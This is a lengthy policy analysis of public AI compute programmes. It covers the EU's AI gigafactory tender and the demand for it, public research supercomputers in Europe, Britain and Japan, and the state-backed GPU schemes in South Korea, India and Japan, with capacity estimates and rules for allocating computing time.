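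The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that Portugal would spend up to €200 million on computing time and EuroHPC JU would match that amount. That is the phase 1 budget for a large site. The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors were interested but worried about bureaucracy. Seven weeks before the original closing date, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described Spain's bid as far from meeting the EU's deadlines.

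The Nordic-Baltic group wants to link sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia with a fourth in Sweden, where it had not yet chosen a location, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). It would run all four as a single gigafactory, with Nokia supplying the network between them. Sieker explains that the first stage of training a large model usually needs one big cluster, while later training and inference can run across several places. The bid's usefulness to a model developer would therefore depend a good deal on the requirement for one full-size site.

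### Two extensions and no published bids

The original deadline for both sizes was 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no offers and had moved the deadline to 3 December.

The absence of bids three weeks before a deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies often submit bids of this size in the last few days. Governments' unfinished funding commitments may be more revealing. Under EuroHPC JU's June timetable, national funding commitments had to be firm six weeks before bidding closed, which meant 1 October for the original deadline. On 5 November EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027. The notice in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says member states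 needed more time to finish their budgets and commit funds, so at least part of the delay came from governments.

The deadline for large sites stayed at 3 December. The same notice cancelled everything already in the submission system, for technical reasons, and required bidders to start again through new links. Any valid bid for a large site must therefore have arrived between 5 November and 3 December. In the days after the deadline, the number of bids and the bidders' names were still not public. Bids for medium sites were not yet due.

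### Opening in late 2028 at the earliest

EuroHPC JU planned to select the winners in early 2027, and the sites are supposed to start operating within 18 months of signing. The Commission expects construction to begin in 2027, according to its announcement, reproduced in CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026).

If the winners of the large sites sign in spring 2027, phase 1 should open by autumn 2028. The deadline for medium sites is twelve weeks later than planned, which probably moves their opening to the end of 2028 or early 2029. The expansion takes up to another year, so full-size gigafactories are unlikely before late 2029. They also depend on the EU agreeing its next budget.

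Eighteen months leaves little room for delay. Khazna took about that long to construct the first two Stargate buildings in Abu Dhabi, and was only beginning to test them afterwards. A European consortium that already has a building and a grid connection could be faster.

### Does Europe have enough customers?

In his brief, Sieker argues that the Commission has concentrated on supplying chips and neglected the question of who will use them. He examined existing and planned clusters of more than 30,000 GPUs in the United States and Europe, and found three ways of filling them. Some labs build their own, as xAI did. Others act as anchor tenants for a data centre that someone else builds, as OpenAI does in Abilene. In the rest, a cloud company rents chips to many customers.

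According to Sieker, only leading AI labs need enough computing to be the main customer of a site as big as a gigafactory, and Europe has just one such lab, the French company Mistral. Of the 36 models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by October 2025, US labs had made 28 and Mistral two. Mistral had already arranged to use a large French campus planned by the cloud company Fluidstack.

That leaves the gigafactories with many smaller customers, such as manufacturers, start-ups and universities. They would compete for these customers with "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs and are often cheaper. Some neoclouds, including Nebius and Nscale, are also European, so a gigafactory could not rely on being European to win customers. Sieker recommends offering training, ready-made software and continuing support as well as chips. He also wants bidders to estimate demand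 and show commitments from customers.

EuroHPC JU has adopted some of this advice or reached the same ideas independently. It asks bidders for letters of intent or signed contracts from customers, and it gives credit for services ranging from managed software to ready-to-use AI models. Nscale, which Sieker cites as a competitor, now wants to help run a gigafactory.

The best evidence of European demand comes from Munich, where Deutsche Telekom opened an AI data centre in February 2026 and had sold all its capacity by November. The first stage cost about €1 billion. Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* lists Siemens and Daimler Truck among the customers, and developers are training a German language model called Soofi there. Telekom is doubling the number of chips and raising the site's power to 20 megawatts. Ferri Abolhassan, the Telekom board member responsible, said he could easily fill six or seven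 more floors.

Abolhassan sells this capacity, so his forecast deserves some caution, but the contracts already exist. If the 20 megawatts were all IT power for GB300s, the site would have about 23,000 H100e, nearly the opening size of a medium gigafactory. Telekom has therefore shown demand for roughly one such site in phase 1. The customers are industrial companies and developers, which fits Sieker's view of where European demand will come from. It is much less clear that Europe could fill 600,000 H100e this way.

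European developers have asked for the gigafactories. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, gave the plan its full support in its letter *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026). It shares the aim of not depending solely on suppliers from outside the EU. The letter is good evidence that these companies want access to more computing, but it does not establish how much they would pay for it.

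### The Commission's answer and Telekom's objection

Von der Leyen has cited the response from industry, which she called "overwhelming" in September 2025. But the 77 proposals came from organisations that wanted to set up gigafactories, and their willingness to build with public help doesn't show that the gigafactories will attract customers.

The tender contains a better answer to Sieker. The EU and its member states would themselves be an anchor customer, which would give the operator a guaranteed income to show banks and investors. The specifications promise "exceptional revenue predictability".

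Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, thinks the guarantee is too small. In November he said he had expected public buyers to use 30% to 35% of a gigafactory, but that this percentage applied only to the computing part of the project. He said they would account for 10% to 15% at most in practice. He added that operators would have to reserve 60% of their capacity for the public sector, and that his investors could not finance the resulting idle time.

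Telekom might bid in the tender, so Höttges had an interest in asking for better terms. But his 10% to 15% is close to the 9% to 18% that the phase 1 money would buy at market prices. If his figure of 60% is also correct, public buyers would pay for at most a quarter of the capacity that the operator had to reserve for them.

Höttges did not rule out a bid. Telekom wanted to build in Bavaria but had not yet decided whether to invest. He said that Germany needs at least one gigafactory, and that Telekom does not need one itself but wants one if it can make money from it.

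### American customers and American chips

Bidders can close the gap by renting computing capacity to large foreign companies. The tender allows "global service providers and international industrial partners", such as hyperscalers, to become anchor customers, especially in the early phase. These customers may keep control over the capacity they rent, and their services to their own users may be exempt from some of the gigafactory's sovereignty rules.

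Open Future sees a contradiction in the EU's plan. The EU wants gigafactories so that it depends less on American cloud companies, but those companies are the most likely to rent capacity on the necessary scale. They already occupy much of the new space in European data centres, because owners get a quicker return from a long lease to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A gigafactory that also rented to them could be profitable and still add little to the computing available to European developers.

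The tender has some safeguards against this. Bidders that start with a few big customers need a plan, with dates, for bringing in more European ones. The consortium's lead organisation must be under European control, and data from the site's core operations must stay in the EU under European law. In the June slides, EuroHPC JU also limited users to the EU and a list of friendly countries, and gave direct oversight to a public body made up of the Commission and the paying governments. These rules would protect sensitive European work on the site, but they don't guarantee European companies a particular share of the private capacity.

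The hardware will come mostly from the United States. The Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure access to their chips. EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to consider European processors where these are competitive, particularly in phase 2.

Open Future's broader objection is that the EU is betting on one kind of AI. Very large data centres suit companies that train and run very large models, and these centres will push European developers towards such models. If European companies mostly end up adapting small models to particular industries, they may not need facilities of this size. The two-phase plan partly limits that risk, since governments will see how heavily the first chips are used before much of the phase 2 money is due.

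## Public research supercomputers in Britain, Japan and Europe

The EU's gigafactories have no chips yet, but Japan and several European countries already have AI supercomputers. The largest in Germany, Switzerland, Japan and Britain have a combined computing power of about 46,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Public bodies own the chips, universities and research institutes run them, and scientists apply for time on them.

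### Four machines

| Machine | Opened | AI chips | H100e | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | September 2025 | 23,536 GH200 | 23,500 | 16 MW |
| Alps, Lugano, Switzerland | September 2024 | 10,752 GH200 | 10,800 | 7 MW |
| ABCI 3.0, Kashiwa, Japan | January 2025 | 6,128 H200 | 6,100 | Up to 9 MW |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol, UK | July 2025 | 5,448 GH200 | 5,400 | 5 MW |

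The figure for ABCI 3.0 is an estimate from the rated power of its servers, so its actual consumption is probably lower.

JUPITER's budget of €500 million includes several years of operation, and the EU pays half. Alps cost about 100 million Swiss francs. veda.ng, a personal website that compares national programmes, puts Isambard-AI at about £225 million. ABCI 3.0 belongs to AIST, a national research institute, and Japan's industry ministry funded it, according to the OECD's *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure 3.0 (ABCI 3.0)* (2026).

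The speeds that governments advertise for these machines are not comparable. AIST rates ABCI 3.0 at 6.2 exaflops, or 6.2 quintillion calculations per second. The British government rates its research machines at 21 "AI exaFLOPS", although ABCI 3.0 has 12% more chips than Isambard-AI and almost the same processor. AIST counts 16-bit calculations. The British figure matches the 8-bit speed of Isambard-AI's chips with zero-skipping, which is four times their speed by AIST's measure.

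The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, is a poor guide to AI capacity. It uses a test of high-precision arithmetic, which matters more for simulations than for AI, and it omits the labs' largest clusters. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) puts JUPITER fifth in November 2026, but SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has more than 20 times as many chips. ABCI 3.0 entered the list in 15th place in 2025 with only 416 of its 766 servers running the test, according to the technical profile *ABCI 3.0*.

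Other machines in the EuroHPC network are smaller. Leonardo, in Bologna, has 13,824 A100s, the generation before the H100. Each is worth a little under a third of an H100e, so together they equal about 4,400 H100e. An upgrade called LISA adds 1,328 H100s. State of AI Report lists 4,480 H100s at Barcelona's MareNostrum 5 and 1,528 GH200s at Sweden's Arrhenius, which entered production in June 2026. With JUPITER, these machines total about 35,000 H100e. Finland's LUMI uses AMD chips and is not in that total.

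*Estimating public cluster FLOPS vs. GDP* (Raffel, 2026) tabulated about 80 public clusters and found that Germany, Switzerland, Italy and Finland have unusually large public computing capacity for the size of their economies. In each country, a single machine accounts for most of that capacity.

EuroHPC JU expects its second machine of JUPITER's class, Alice Recoque in France, in 2027. Bologna is also due to get more than 8,000 GB200s, or about 20,000 H100 equivalents. That would nearly match JUPITER, but as of October 2026 the chips had only been announced.

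### What comes after ABCI 3.0

AIST does not appear to have named a successor to ABCI 3.0. Japan's next flagship machine is FugakuNEXT, which the research institute RIKEN is developing to replace its supercomputer Fugaku around 2030.

Fugaku was the fastest machine on the TOP500 in 2020, but it has no GPUs. FugakuNEXT will be the first Japanese flagship supercomputer to use them. AIwire's *RIKEN Launches International Initiative with Fujitsu and NVIDIA for ‘FugakuNEXT’ Development* (2025) reports that Nvidia leads the design of the GPU part and Fujitsu the basic design of the whole system. According to Japan.co.jp, RIKEN released a technical report on the basic design in May 2026.

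RIKEN's *FugakuNEXT* describes a machine that should perform among the world's best in both AI and simulation. The machine is meant for research that combines the two, often with automated experiments and real-time data. For example, a chemist could train a model on simulated molecules, use it to choose which molecules to simulate next, and run both the model and the simulations on the same machine.

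FugakuNEXT would therefore not be a direct replacement for ABCI 3.0, which AIST built mainly for generative AI. HPE, the American company that supplied ABCI 3.0, described it in 2024 as a cloud service for companies as well as public bodies. RIKEN is also studying what should follow the smaller public systems around Japan. One reason it gives for planning their successors together with the flagship is the growing variety of AI work in science (RIKEN, 2025).

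### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers, small companies and public bodies free computing time. It opened in July 2025 with Isambard-AI and Dawn, a Cambridge machine with 1,024 Intel chips. Dawn's chips provide about 860 H100e, based on their 8-bit speed. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) puts the budget for AIRR's first stage at £250 million, which would leave roughly £25 million for Dawn.

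Neither machine gained chips in its first nine months. *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to a parliamentary question (Narayan, 2026), gives the same chip counts for April 2026 as for the launch.

The first addition was Zenith, which opened in Cambridge in June 2026. BeBeez (2026) reports that it cost £36 million, or $48 million, and that Cambridge had not revealed its precise specifications. University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* lists eight AMD MI355X chips in each server. An MI355X is worth about 2.5 H100e, so two rough estimates of Zenith's size are possible:

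- **From the price.** Raffel reckons on about 100,000 Canadian dollars per chip for a complete system with Nvidia's B200, a comparable chip. At that price, Zenith would have around 700 chips, or 1,700 H100e.
- **From the publicity.** Cambridge promised a sixfold boost to its supercomputing. If that means six times Dawn's AI capacity, Zenith has about 5,200 H100e. But it would then have cost only about $24,000 per chip, servers included, which looks too cheap.

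Dawn may have left the programme since then. A government notice in July still listed it, but the current *AI Research Resource* page offers only Isambard-AI and Zenith.

Edinburgh's new national supercomputer is a separate project. An earlier government planned one, but Labour halted it after taking office in 2024, saying that nobody had allocated the money. In 2025 Labour committed up to £750 million to a new version for both simulation and AI, which was due to start in 2027.

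EPCC, the University of Edinburgh centre that will run the successor to the ARCHER2 supercomputer, now expects to announce the winning supplier in early 2027 and open the service in the first quarter of 2028 (EPCC, 2026). The new machine will have 24 megawatts available, enough for about 27,000 H100 equivalents if it used GB300s. ARCHER2 was due to close in November 2026, more than a year before the new service begins. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, called the decision to close it inexplicable.

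### The twentyfold target

In July 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised to make AIRR 20 times larger by 2030. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) gives the increase as 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS. The conversion to H100e is short:

1. An H100 performs 3,958 trillion 8-bit calculations per second with zero-skipping.
2. Dividing 21 exaFLOPS by that speed gives about 5,300 H100e. Isambard-AI alone accounts for the whole baseline.
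3. Dividing 420 exaFLOPS by the same speed gives about 106,000 H100e.

Britain is therefore aiming for roughly the computing power of one large EU gigafactory. By late 2026, Isambard-AI and Zenith together had between 7,100 and 10,600 H100e, or 1.3 to 2 times the baseline. DSIT planned a slow start and expected annual spending to rise to more than £300 million in 2029.

DSIT has promised over £1 billion for the expansion. The largest item is a £750 million supercomputer that the prime minister announced in June 2026. It is separate from the Edinburgh machine, for which the maximum is also £750 million. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) reserves £400 million of the new machine's budget for specialised chips, which DSIT hopes will create a market for British designs. The other £350 million has to cover chips from established suppliers, the data centre and its infrastructure.

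DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to possible hosts, schedules the first 10 megawatts for early 2028 and a total of 20 to 30 megawatts for the financial year 2029/30. These figures cover the whole data centre, including cooling. If the machine used only GB300s, 30 megawatts would support 20,000 to 31,000 H100e, depending on cooling efficiency. Epoch AI's projection for the later part of Stargate UAE assumes about 2,200 H100e per megawatt. At that density, the British machine would provide up to 66,000 H100e, and AIRR would still be about 30,000 short.

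The budget is also tight. Adding some 100,000 H100e for £1 billion means paying about £10,000 for each, whereas Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per H100e. Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE works out at about £14,000, but that project is much larger and G42 can presumably negotiate better prices.

DSIT also plans to rent cloud computing for AIRR. If the £750 million is part of the £1 billion, a little over £200 million remains for this. At $2 per H100e-hour, that would be enough to rent about 16,000 H100e for one year.

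DSIT could reach the 420-exaFLOPS target with half as many of Nvidia's newer chips if it counted 4-bit calculations instead of 8-bit ones. These chips do 4-bit calculations twice as fast, and the roadmap defines an exaFLOP by the number of calculations per second, without fixing their precision. 4-bit arithmetic is also useful for inference, a priority for the new machine.

The timetable is also tight. Organisations interested in hosting the machine had until August 2026 to reply, and DSIT still had to run a formal selection. It had planned to award the first £150 million of chip orders that summer. On 7 December, *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026), from DSIT's successor DBIST, announced money for three British chip companies. The similar sum suggests this may be the delayed award. The twentyfold target is still possible, but only if the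 main machine opens on time and either chips become much cheaper or the target is defined generously.

### How researchers get time

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, awards much of the time on Isambard-AI. It measures grants in GPU-hours, each of which is the use of one chip for one hour. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three application routes. The last column below converts each grant into the number of chips it could keep running continuously for the whole period, taken as a year for Open Access.

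| Route | Who it is for | GPU-hours | Period | Chips held continuously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, industry and elsewhere | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Up to 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Up to 9 |
| AI Open Access | UK organisations working in priority fields | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 6 to 160 |

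Gateway and Rapid Access grants have no closing date and suit first projects, such as testing whether a program runs well on many chips. Under an earlier route for larger projects, UKRI expected applicants to have already used one of these grants. If they had not, it treated the first month of the large grant as a trial and withheld the rest until the project had proved feasible.

The *AI open access call* (2026), which closed in July, sets out the rules for the largest grants. Its priority fields were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. Applicants had to explain why their research needed more computing and show that they had used GPUs before.

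Applicants peer-review each other's proposals. UKRI sends each applicant up to five proposals to score, and automatically rejects the proposal of anyone who misses the deadline. It divides applicants into pools so that nobody's scores affect the ranking of their own proposal. UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers. The top tier gets computing time first, and a partial lottery can decide between proposals in the middle tier until the budget runs out. UKRI and the science ministry make the final decision.

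Winners get computing time but no money. Universities don't have to contribute anything, but companies must pay part of the project's cost. In industrial research, for example, the free computing can make up at most 70% of a small company's eligible project costs and 60% of a medium-sized company's.

The largest possible grant, 1.4 million GPU-hours over 12 months, works out like this:

1. A year has 8,760 hours, so a chip that never stops uses 8,760 GPU-hours.
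2. 1.4 million divided by 8,760 is 160 chips.
3. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, so the project holds 2.9% of the machine.

Renting the same amount of time would cost $1.8 million to $2.8 million at $1.30 to $2 an hour. The grant is generous for a university group, but it would cover only about 7% of a training run the size of GPT-4o's, which needs around 19 million chip-hours on the assumptions used earlier. The whole call offered 8 million GPU-hours, enough for five grants of the maximum size and about 17% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

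Some users don't go through UKRI's calls. The roadmap guarantees computing for the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and for the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British start-ups. Permanent academic staff at the University of Bristol can also apply for a separate allocation on Isambard. The government has not published how many hours each group uses. A comparison on veda.ng found the same gap in American, European and Indian programmes, so readers cannot tell how busy most public machines are.

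There is some evidence that AIRR is filling up. According to Salmon, the consultancy London Economics found in an official evaluation that capacity met demand in the first months, but was beginning to constrain it as the Sovereign AI programme allocated more computing time.

A forecast by another consultancy, Technopolis, is less convincing. According to Salmon, it puts current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, enough to keep about 4 million H100s busy around the clock. That is at least a quarter of all the AI computing that was probably running worldwide at the end of 2025, so the figure is far too high unless it covers much more than British users.

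Most public clusters elsewhere also award computing time by application, according to Raffel. EuroHPC JU and the host country each allocate a share of the time on the shared EuroHPC machines. The network's AI factories have separate calls for applications from start-ups and other companies, in addition to the scientific calls.

### A shared machine and a lab's pool

British universities alone ran 414 projects on AIRR during the evaluation period. If all had used Isambard-AI at once in equal shares, each would have had 13 chips. In practice, projects start and finish at different times and a few get much more, but AIRR's users still have hundreds of separate aims. A frontier lab's researchers also compete for chips, but they have the same management, which can stop some projects to speed up another.

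If a university group with the largest grant discovered a better way to train models and wanted to try it on 2,000 chips for two months, it would need 2.9 million GPU-hours, twice the maximum grant. The group would have to wait for another call, write a proposal, review other applicants' proposals and possibly depend on a lottery. In the 2026 call, the earliest start was more than five weeks after the closing date. A lab's managers could free 2,000 chips overnight by pausing less promising experiments.

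UKRI's quotas also prevent a group from using its grant in one burst. A group running on all of Isambard-AI's chips would use up 1.4 million GPU-hours in less than 11 days, but UKRI spreads each project's use over the life of the project so that others can plan their work. This is fair to scientists with small grants, though it makes Isambard-AI less useful for training one large model.

Governments can override these rules. UKRI and the ministry may pause any AIRR user's work to make room for high-priority projects or urgent national needs, though they promise as much notice as possible. Researchers have also used large parts of Alps to train Apertus, an open Swiss language model. But even if a government cleared its whole machine, the machine's size would limit what it could train. JUPITER has fewer than 24,000 chips, while OpenAI probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s to train GPT-4.5.

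### Are public machines in a race with the labs?

A supporter of public supercomputers could reply that this comparison misses their purpose, which is to help scientists with questions that AI companies have little reason to study and to train people to use large computers. On that view, hundreds of modest projects are better than one very large model. DSIT's example of such a project is Astronomical AI, a small British company that used Isambard-AI to train software for diagnosing lung cancer and planning radiotherapy, work that does not need 100,000 chips.

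British research funding partly follows this reasoning. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, describes a grassroots approach based on the view that Britain cannot beat big technology companies by outspending them on computing.

The results so far support the scientific case only weakly. About two-fifths of AIRR's users told London Economics that access had led to new innovations, products or services, but they were reporting on their own work and had received the computing free. A companion report estimates a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending on AI computing, but the government commissioned the report, and the programme is too young for anyone to have measured most of the benefits.

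The government has also made larger claims than supporters need to justify these machines. The roadmap has a section called "A global race", and DSIT promises that the next machine will give researchers capabilities "at the frontier of global AI infrastructure". A few thousand well-managed chips are useful for developing better cancer software and training more engineers, even though OpenAI has hundreds of times as many. But the size of the machines and the rules for sharing them are serious obstacles to testing new methods at the scale of the leading models.

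## Government chips run by companies in South Korea, India and Japan

South Korea, India and Japan leave much of their newest AI computing to private cloud companies. The South Korean government buys chips and has companies run them. India's government approves suppliers and pays part of the bill when a start-up or university rents from them. Japan's economy ministry helps companies buy chips that they then rent out commercially. None of the three governments has to build and staff the data centres itself, but national totals can easily include chips that belong to companies.

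### The 260,000 chips promised to South Korea

On 31 October 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced that South Korea would add more than 260,000 of its GPUs. Nam (2026), in *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*, reports that 60,000 are for Naver Cloud and 50,000 each are for Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai Motor Group and the government. Companies get 210,000 of the chips, or 81%, and decide how to use them.

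If all 260,000 chips were GB300s, they would equal about 658,000 H100e. But State of AI Report says the mix includes the RTX PRO 6000, a less powerful server card, and still lists the whole total as announced. Its index gives counts of running chips for only a few Korean corporate clusters, such as 4,000 B200s at Naver and just over 1,000 at SK Telecom.

South Korea's science ministry plans to buy 35,000 of the government's 50,000 chips directly and get the other 15,000 through a planned National AI Computing Center. The centre is a joint venture with a group of companies led by Samsung SDS. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project* puts the investment at 2.5 trillion won, about $1.9 billion. Construction began in August 2026. Officials said then that 15,000 chips by 2028 was only a target, and that they had not decided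 what share of the centre would go to public users, according to Money Today's *B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible* (2026).

The direct purchases come in three rounds:

| Budget year | Cost (trillion won) | Chips | For government projects | For the operators | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.46 | 13,136 | 10,456 | 2,680 | Running |
| 2026 | 2.08 | 9,704 | 6,376 | 3,328 | First trials, full service from 2027 |
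| 2027 | 3.85 | 10,080 | Not announced | Not announced | Planned |

The last row comes from a ministry document that the office of Lee Jeong-heon, an opposition-neutral source of parliamentary records, obtained.

Accounts differ on whether the first round is part of the 260,000 chips. NVIDIA's *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution* calls it the initial wave of the government's 50,000, whereas The Asia Business Daily's *Initial Batch of Nvidia GPUs Arrives in Korea* describes it as separate. NVIDIA's version fits the purchases better. The three rounds come close to the planned 35,000 chips, at 32,920, only if the total includes both the first round and the chips that operators keep for themselves. If so, the government's share of the 260,000 includes thousands of chips for private use.

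### From purchase to use

The first round began with a supplementary budget in May 2025. Four companies bid to host the chips, and in July the ministry chose three: NHN Cloud, Kakao and Naver Cloud. The OECD's entry on the programme, *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), gives each company's allocation:

| Operator | Chips hosted | For government projects | For the operator |
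|---|---|---|---|
| NHN Cloud | 7,656 B200 | 6,120 | 1,536 |
| Kakao | 2,424 B200 | 2,040 | 384 |
| Naver Cloud | 3,056 H200 | 2,296 | 760 |

NHN installed its chips in a data centre in Seoul. It arranged the government's 6,120 chips into one cluster of 4,080 and another of 2,040. Kakao built a single cluster of 2,040. DigitalToday reports that the state manages NHN's installation as a national asset, and that researchers and companies have been using some of it since 1 April 2026.

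Besides a hosting contract, the operators get chips for their own use. NHN expected about 300 billion won ($220 million) of revenue from the project, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NHN Expects 300 Billion KRW Revenue from Government GPU Project*, and it has 1,536 chips for its own business. In the second round, Naver will host 4,120 chips until 2031. In return, it may use 1,576 of them itself, a right worth 245.7 billion won according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Secures Rights to Use 1,576 GPUs in Government Project*.

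Operators kept 20% of the chips in the first round and will keep 34% in the second. A shortage of data centre space may have strengthened their bargaining position. NHN and Kakao stayed out of the second round, reportedly because they could not easily find more room. NHN's site has 20 megawatts and a PUE of 1.34, which leaves about 1,950 watts of IT power for each of its 7,656 B200s. That is close to what such chips need, so the first-round chips probably take up most of the site's capacity.

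### Who gets the Korean chips, and on what terms

NIPA, the government agency that runs the programme, divides the chips among teams building national AI models, projects chosen by ministries, and applicants from companies, universities and research institutes. In December 2025 the ministry offered the applicants 4,336 chips, the government's entire share of the chips at Kakao and Naver, which left its 6,120 chips at NHN. Wowtale's *Korea’s National AI Project Puts 264 GPUs Within Reach of SMEs* (2026) reports that the ministries' projects received about 3,000 chips.

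LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif Technologies, four teams competing to build a national model, have also used NHN's site since August 2026. If the ministries' 3,000 chips are at NHN too, the four teams have about 3,100 B200s between them, or fewer than 800 each.

Other users have to apply. Ministry of Science and ICT and NIPA's *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」사용자 수시 모집 공고문* (2026), the call that opened in April, sets these terms:

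- **Who may apply.** Small and medium-sized companies, universities, hospitals and research institutes. Each professor's laboratory may have one project.
- **How much.** Between 16 and 128 B200s, or between 16 and 256 H200s, until the end of 2026 at the latest.
- **Price.** Universities and research institutes pay nothing but must publish their results. Companies pay 800,000 won a month for each B200, and companies whose chief executive is 39 or younger pay half.
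- **Selection.** Experts score each proposal out of 100 and reject anything below 70. They may interview applicants who want 32 or more B200s.

The largest grant, of 128 B200s, is generous by public standards. A B200 is slightly slower than a GB200, at about 2.3 H100e, so the grant provides about 290 H100e. The largest grant on Britain's Isambard-AI provides 160 H100e.

The company price is about $0.82 per chip-hour. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs* described the planned fee as 5% to 10% of the market price, but $0.82 is about a quarter of the $3.30 an hour that renters were paying for a GB200 in August 2025. The ministry may have been comparing its fee with the much higher list prices of Korean clouds.

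*「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 수시 모집 공모 안내서* (2026), the applicant guide from the Ministry of Science and ICT and NIPA, bans using the chips to run a commercial service. It also bans programs that keep a chip busy without doing AI work, which users might run because NIPA can take chips back from projects that use them too little.

Idle chips are a problem for South Korea's programme. On 9 November 2026 a vice minister said that the 10,000 GPUs from the 2025 budget had arrived and were in use. Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* reported that only 51.8% of 10,104 allocated chips were in use in September, across 215 projects. The vice minister may have meant that every chip had been assigned to a project. *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* (남 and 한, 2026) found a similar pattern in an older government scheme, where 70% of the GPUs ran at less than half their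 capacity.

For 2027, NIPA plans to favour applicants who have their data and staff ready. Users whose chips are at most 20% busy for the first two months will have to submit a plan and could lose the chips if they do not improve, as 최 (2026) reports in *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계*.

### India's accredited suppliers

India has 11 projects in CNAS's index, more than any other country. The largest programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion over five years. It covers training courses, datasets and start-up funding as well as computing.

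Cloud companies, not the Mission, buy the chips and bear most of the loss if nobody rents them. The companies bid to rent out particular models of GPU at a fixed hourly price, and the Mission accredits the successful bidders, a process that Indian officials call "empanelment". The Mission then approves users and pays about 40% of their bills.

In March 2026 a minister told parliament that the Mission had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation* reports a later increase to 62,000 and a goal of 200,000. These figures count chips that suppliers have agreed to offer. The numbers installed and used are much lower:

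| Stage | GPUs | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited | 38,231 | Minister, March 2026 |
| Installed | About 17,300 of 34,333 then approved | Press report, mid-2025 |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 of 33,099 committed | Letter to suppliers, reported by August 2026 |
| Actually used | 7,418 of the same 33,099 | Same letter |

The installed figure comes from Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. The last two rows come from a letter that *The Economic Times* reported and veda.ng cites. The government has not published the letter, so the 22% utilisation rate is less certain than the minister's total.

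Money is one likely constraint. By February 2026 the Mission had received ₹4.0 billion for all its activities, less than 4% of its budget. At the tender's monthly rate for an H100, ₹134 an hour, a 40% subsidy on all 38,231 GPUs for a year would cost about ₹18 billion, more than four times that amount. This estimate is probably too high, because many of the chips are cheaper than an H100.

The Indian government advertises a price of ₹65 an hour, but veda.ng found prices near that level in the tender only for weaker chips such as Nvidia's L4. An H100 cost ₹153 an hour on demand, and a B200 cost ₹323.

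The subsidy has nevertheless given one start-up, Sarvam AI, a lot of computing. It reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months to build an Indian language model. The bill was ₹2.47 billion, of which the government paid ₹0.99 billion in exchange for debt that could convert into a stake of 1% to 2% in the company. Six months on 4,096 chips is about 18 million chip-hours, close to the 19 million in the earlier estimate for GPT-4o.

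Sarvam's supplier was Yotta, a private data centre company with 8,192 H100s in operation. Yotta plans a site in Greater Noida, near Delhi, with 20,736 B300s, equivalent to about 47,000 H100s and twice the capacity of Germany's JUPITER. It aimed to open the site in August 2026, but on 1 October State of AI Report still listed the chips as only announced. Yotta would own the chips, and the Indian government could direct only those for which it approved the users and paid the subsidy.

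### Japan's subsidies for commercial clouds

Japan's economy ministry, METI, approved five companies for subsidies in April 2024 and added SoftBank soon afterwards. According to NVIDIA, the six could receive about ¥114.6 billion ($740 million) in total.

| Company | Maximum subsidy (billion yen) |
|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | 50.1 |
| SoftBank | About 42.1 |
| KDDI | 10.2 |
| Highreso | 7.7 |
| Rutilea and AI Fukushima | 2.6 |
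| GMO Internet | 1.9 |

SoftBank has about 2,000 A100-generation chips, 4,000 H100-generation chips, more than 4,000 B200s and 1,224 GB200s. Together they equal roughly 17,000 H100e, nearly three times the capacity of the publicly owned ABCI 3.0. The subsidy paid for only part of this fleet, and SoftBank trains its own models as well as renting out chips. SoftBank (2026) announced that customers could use its GB200s for training and inference, and the company then began selling a GPU cloud service to businesses in October 2026.

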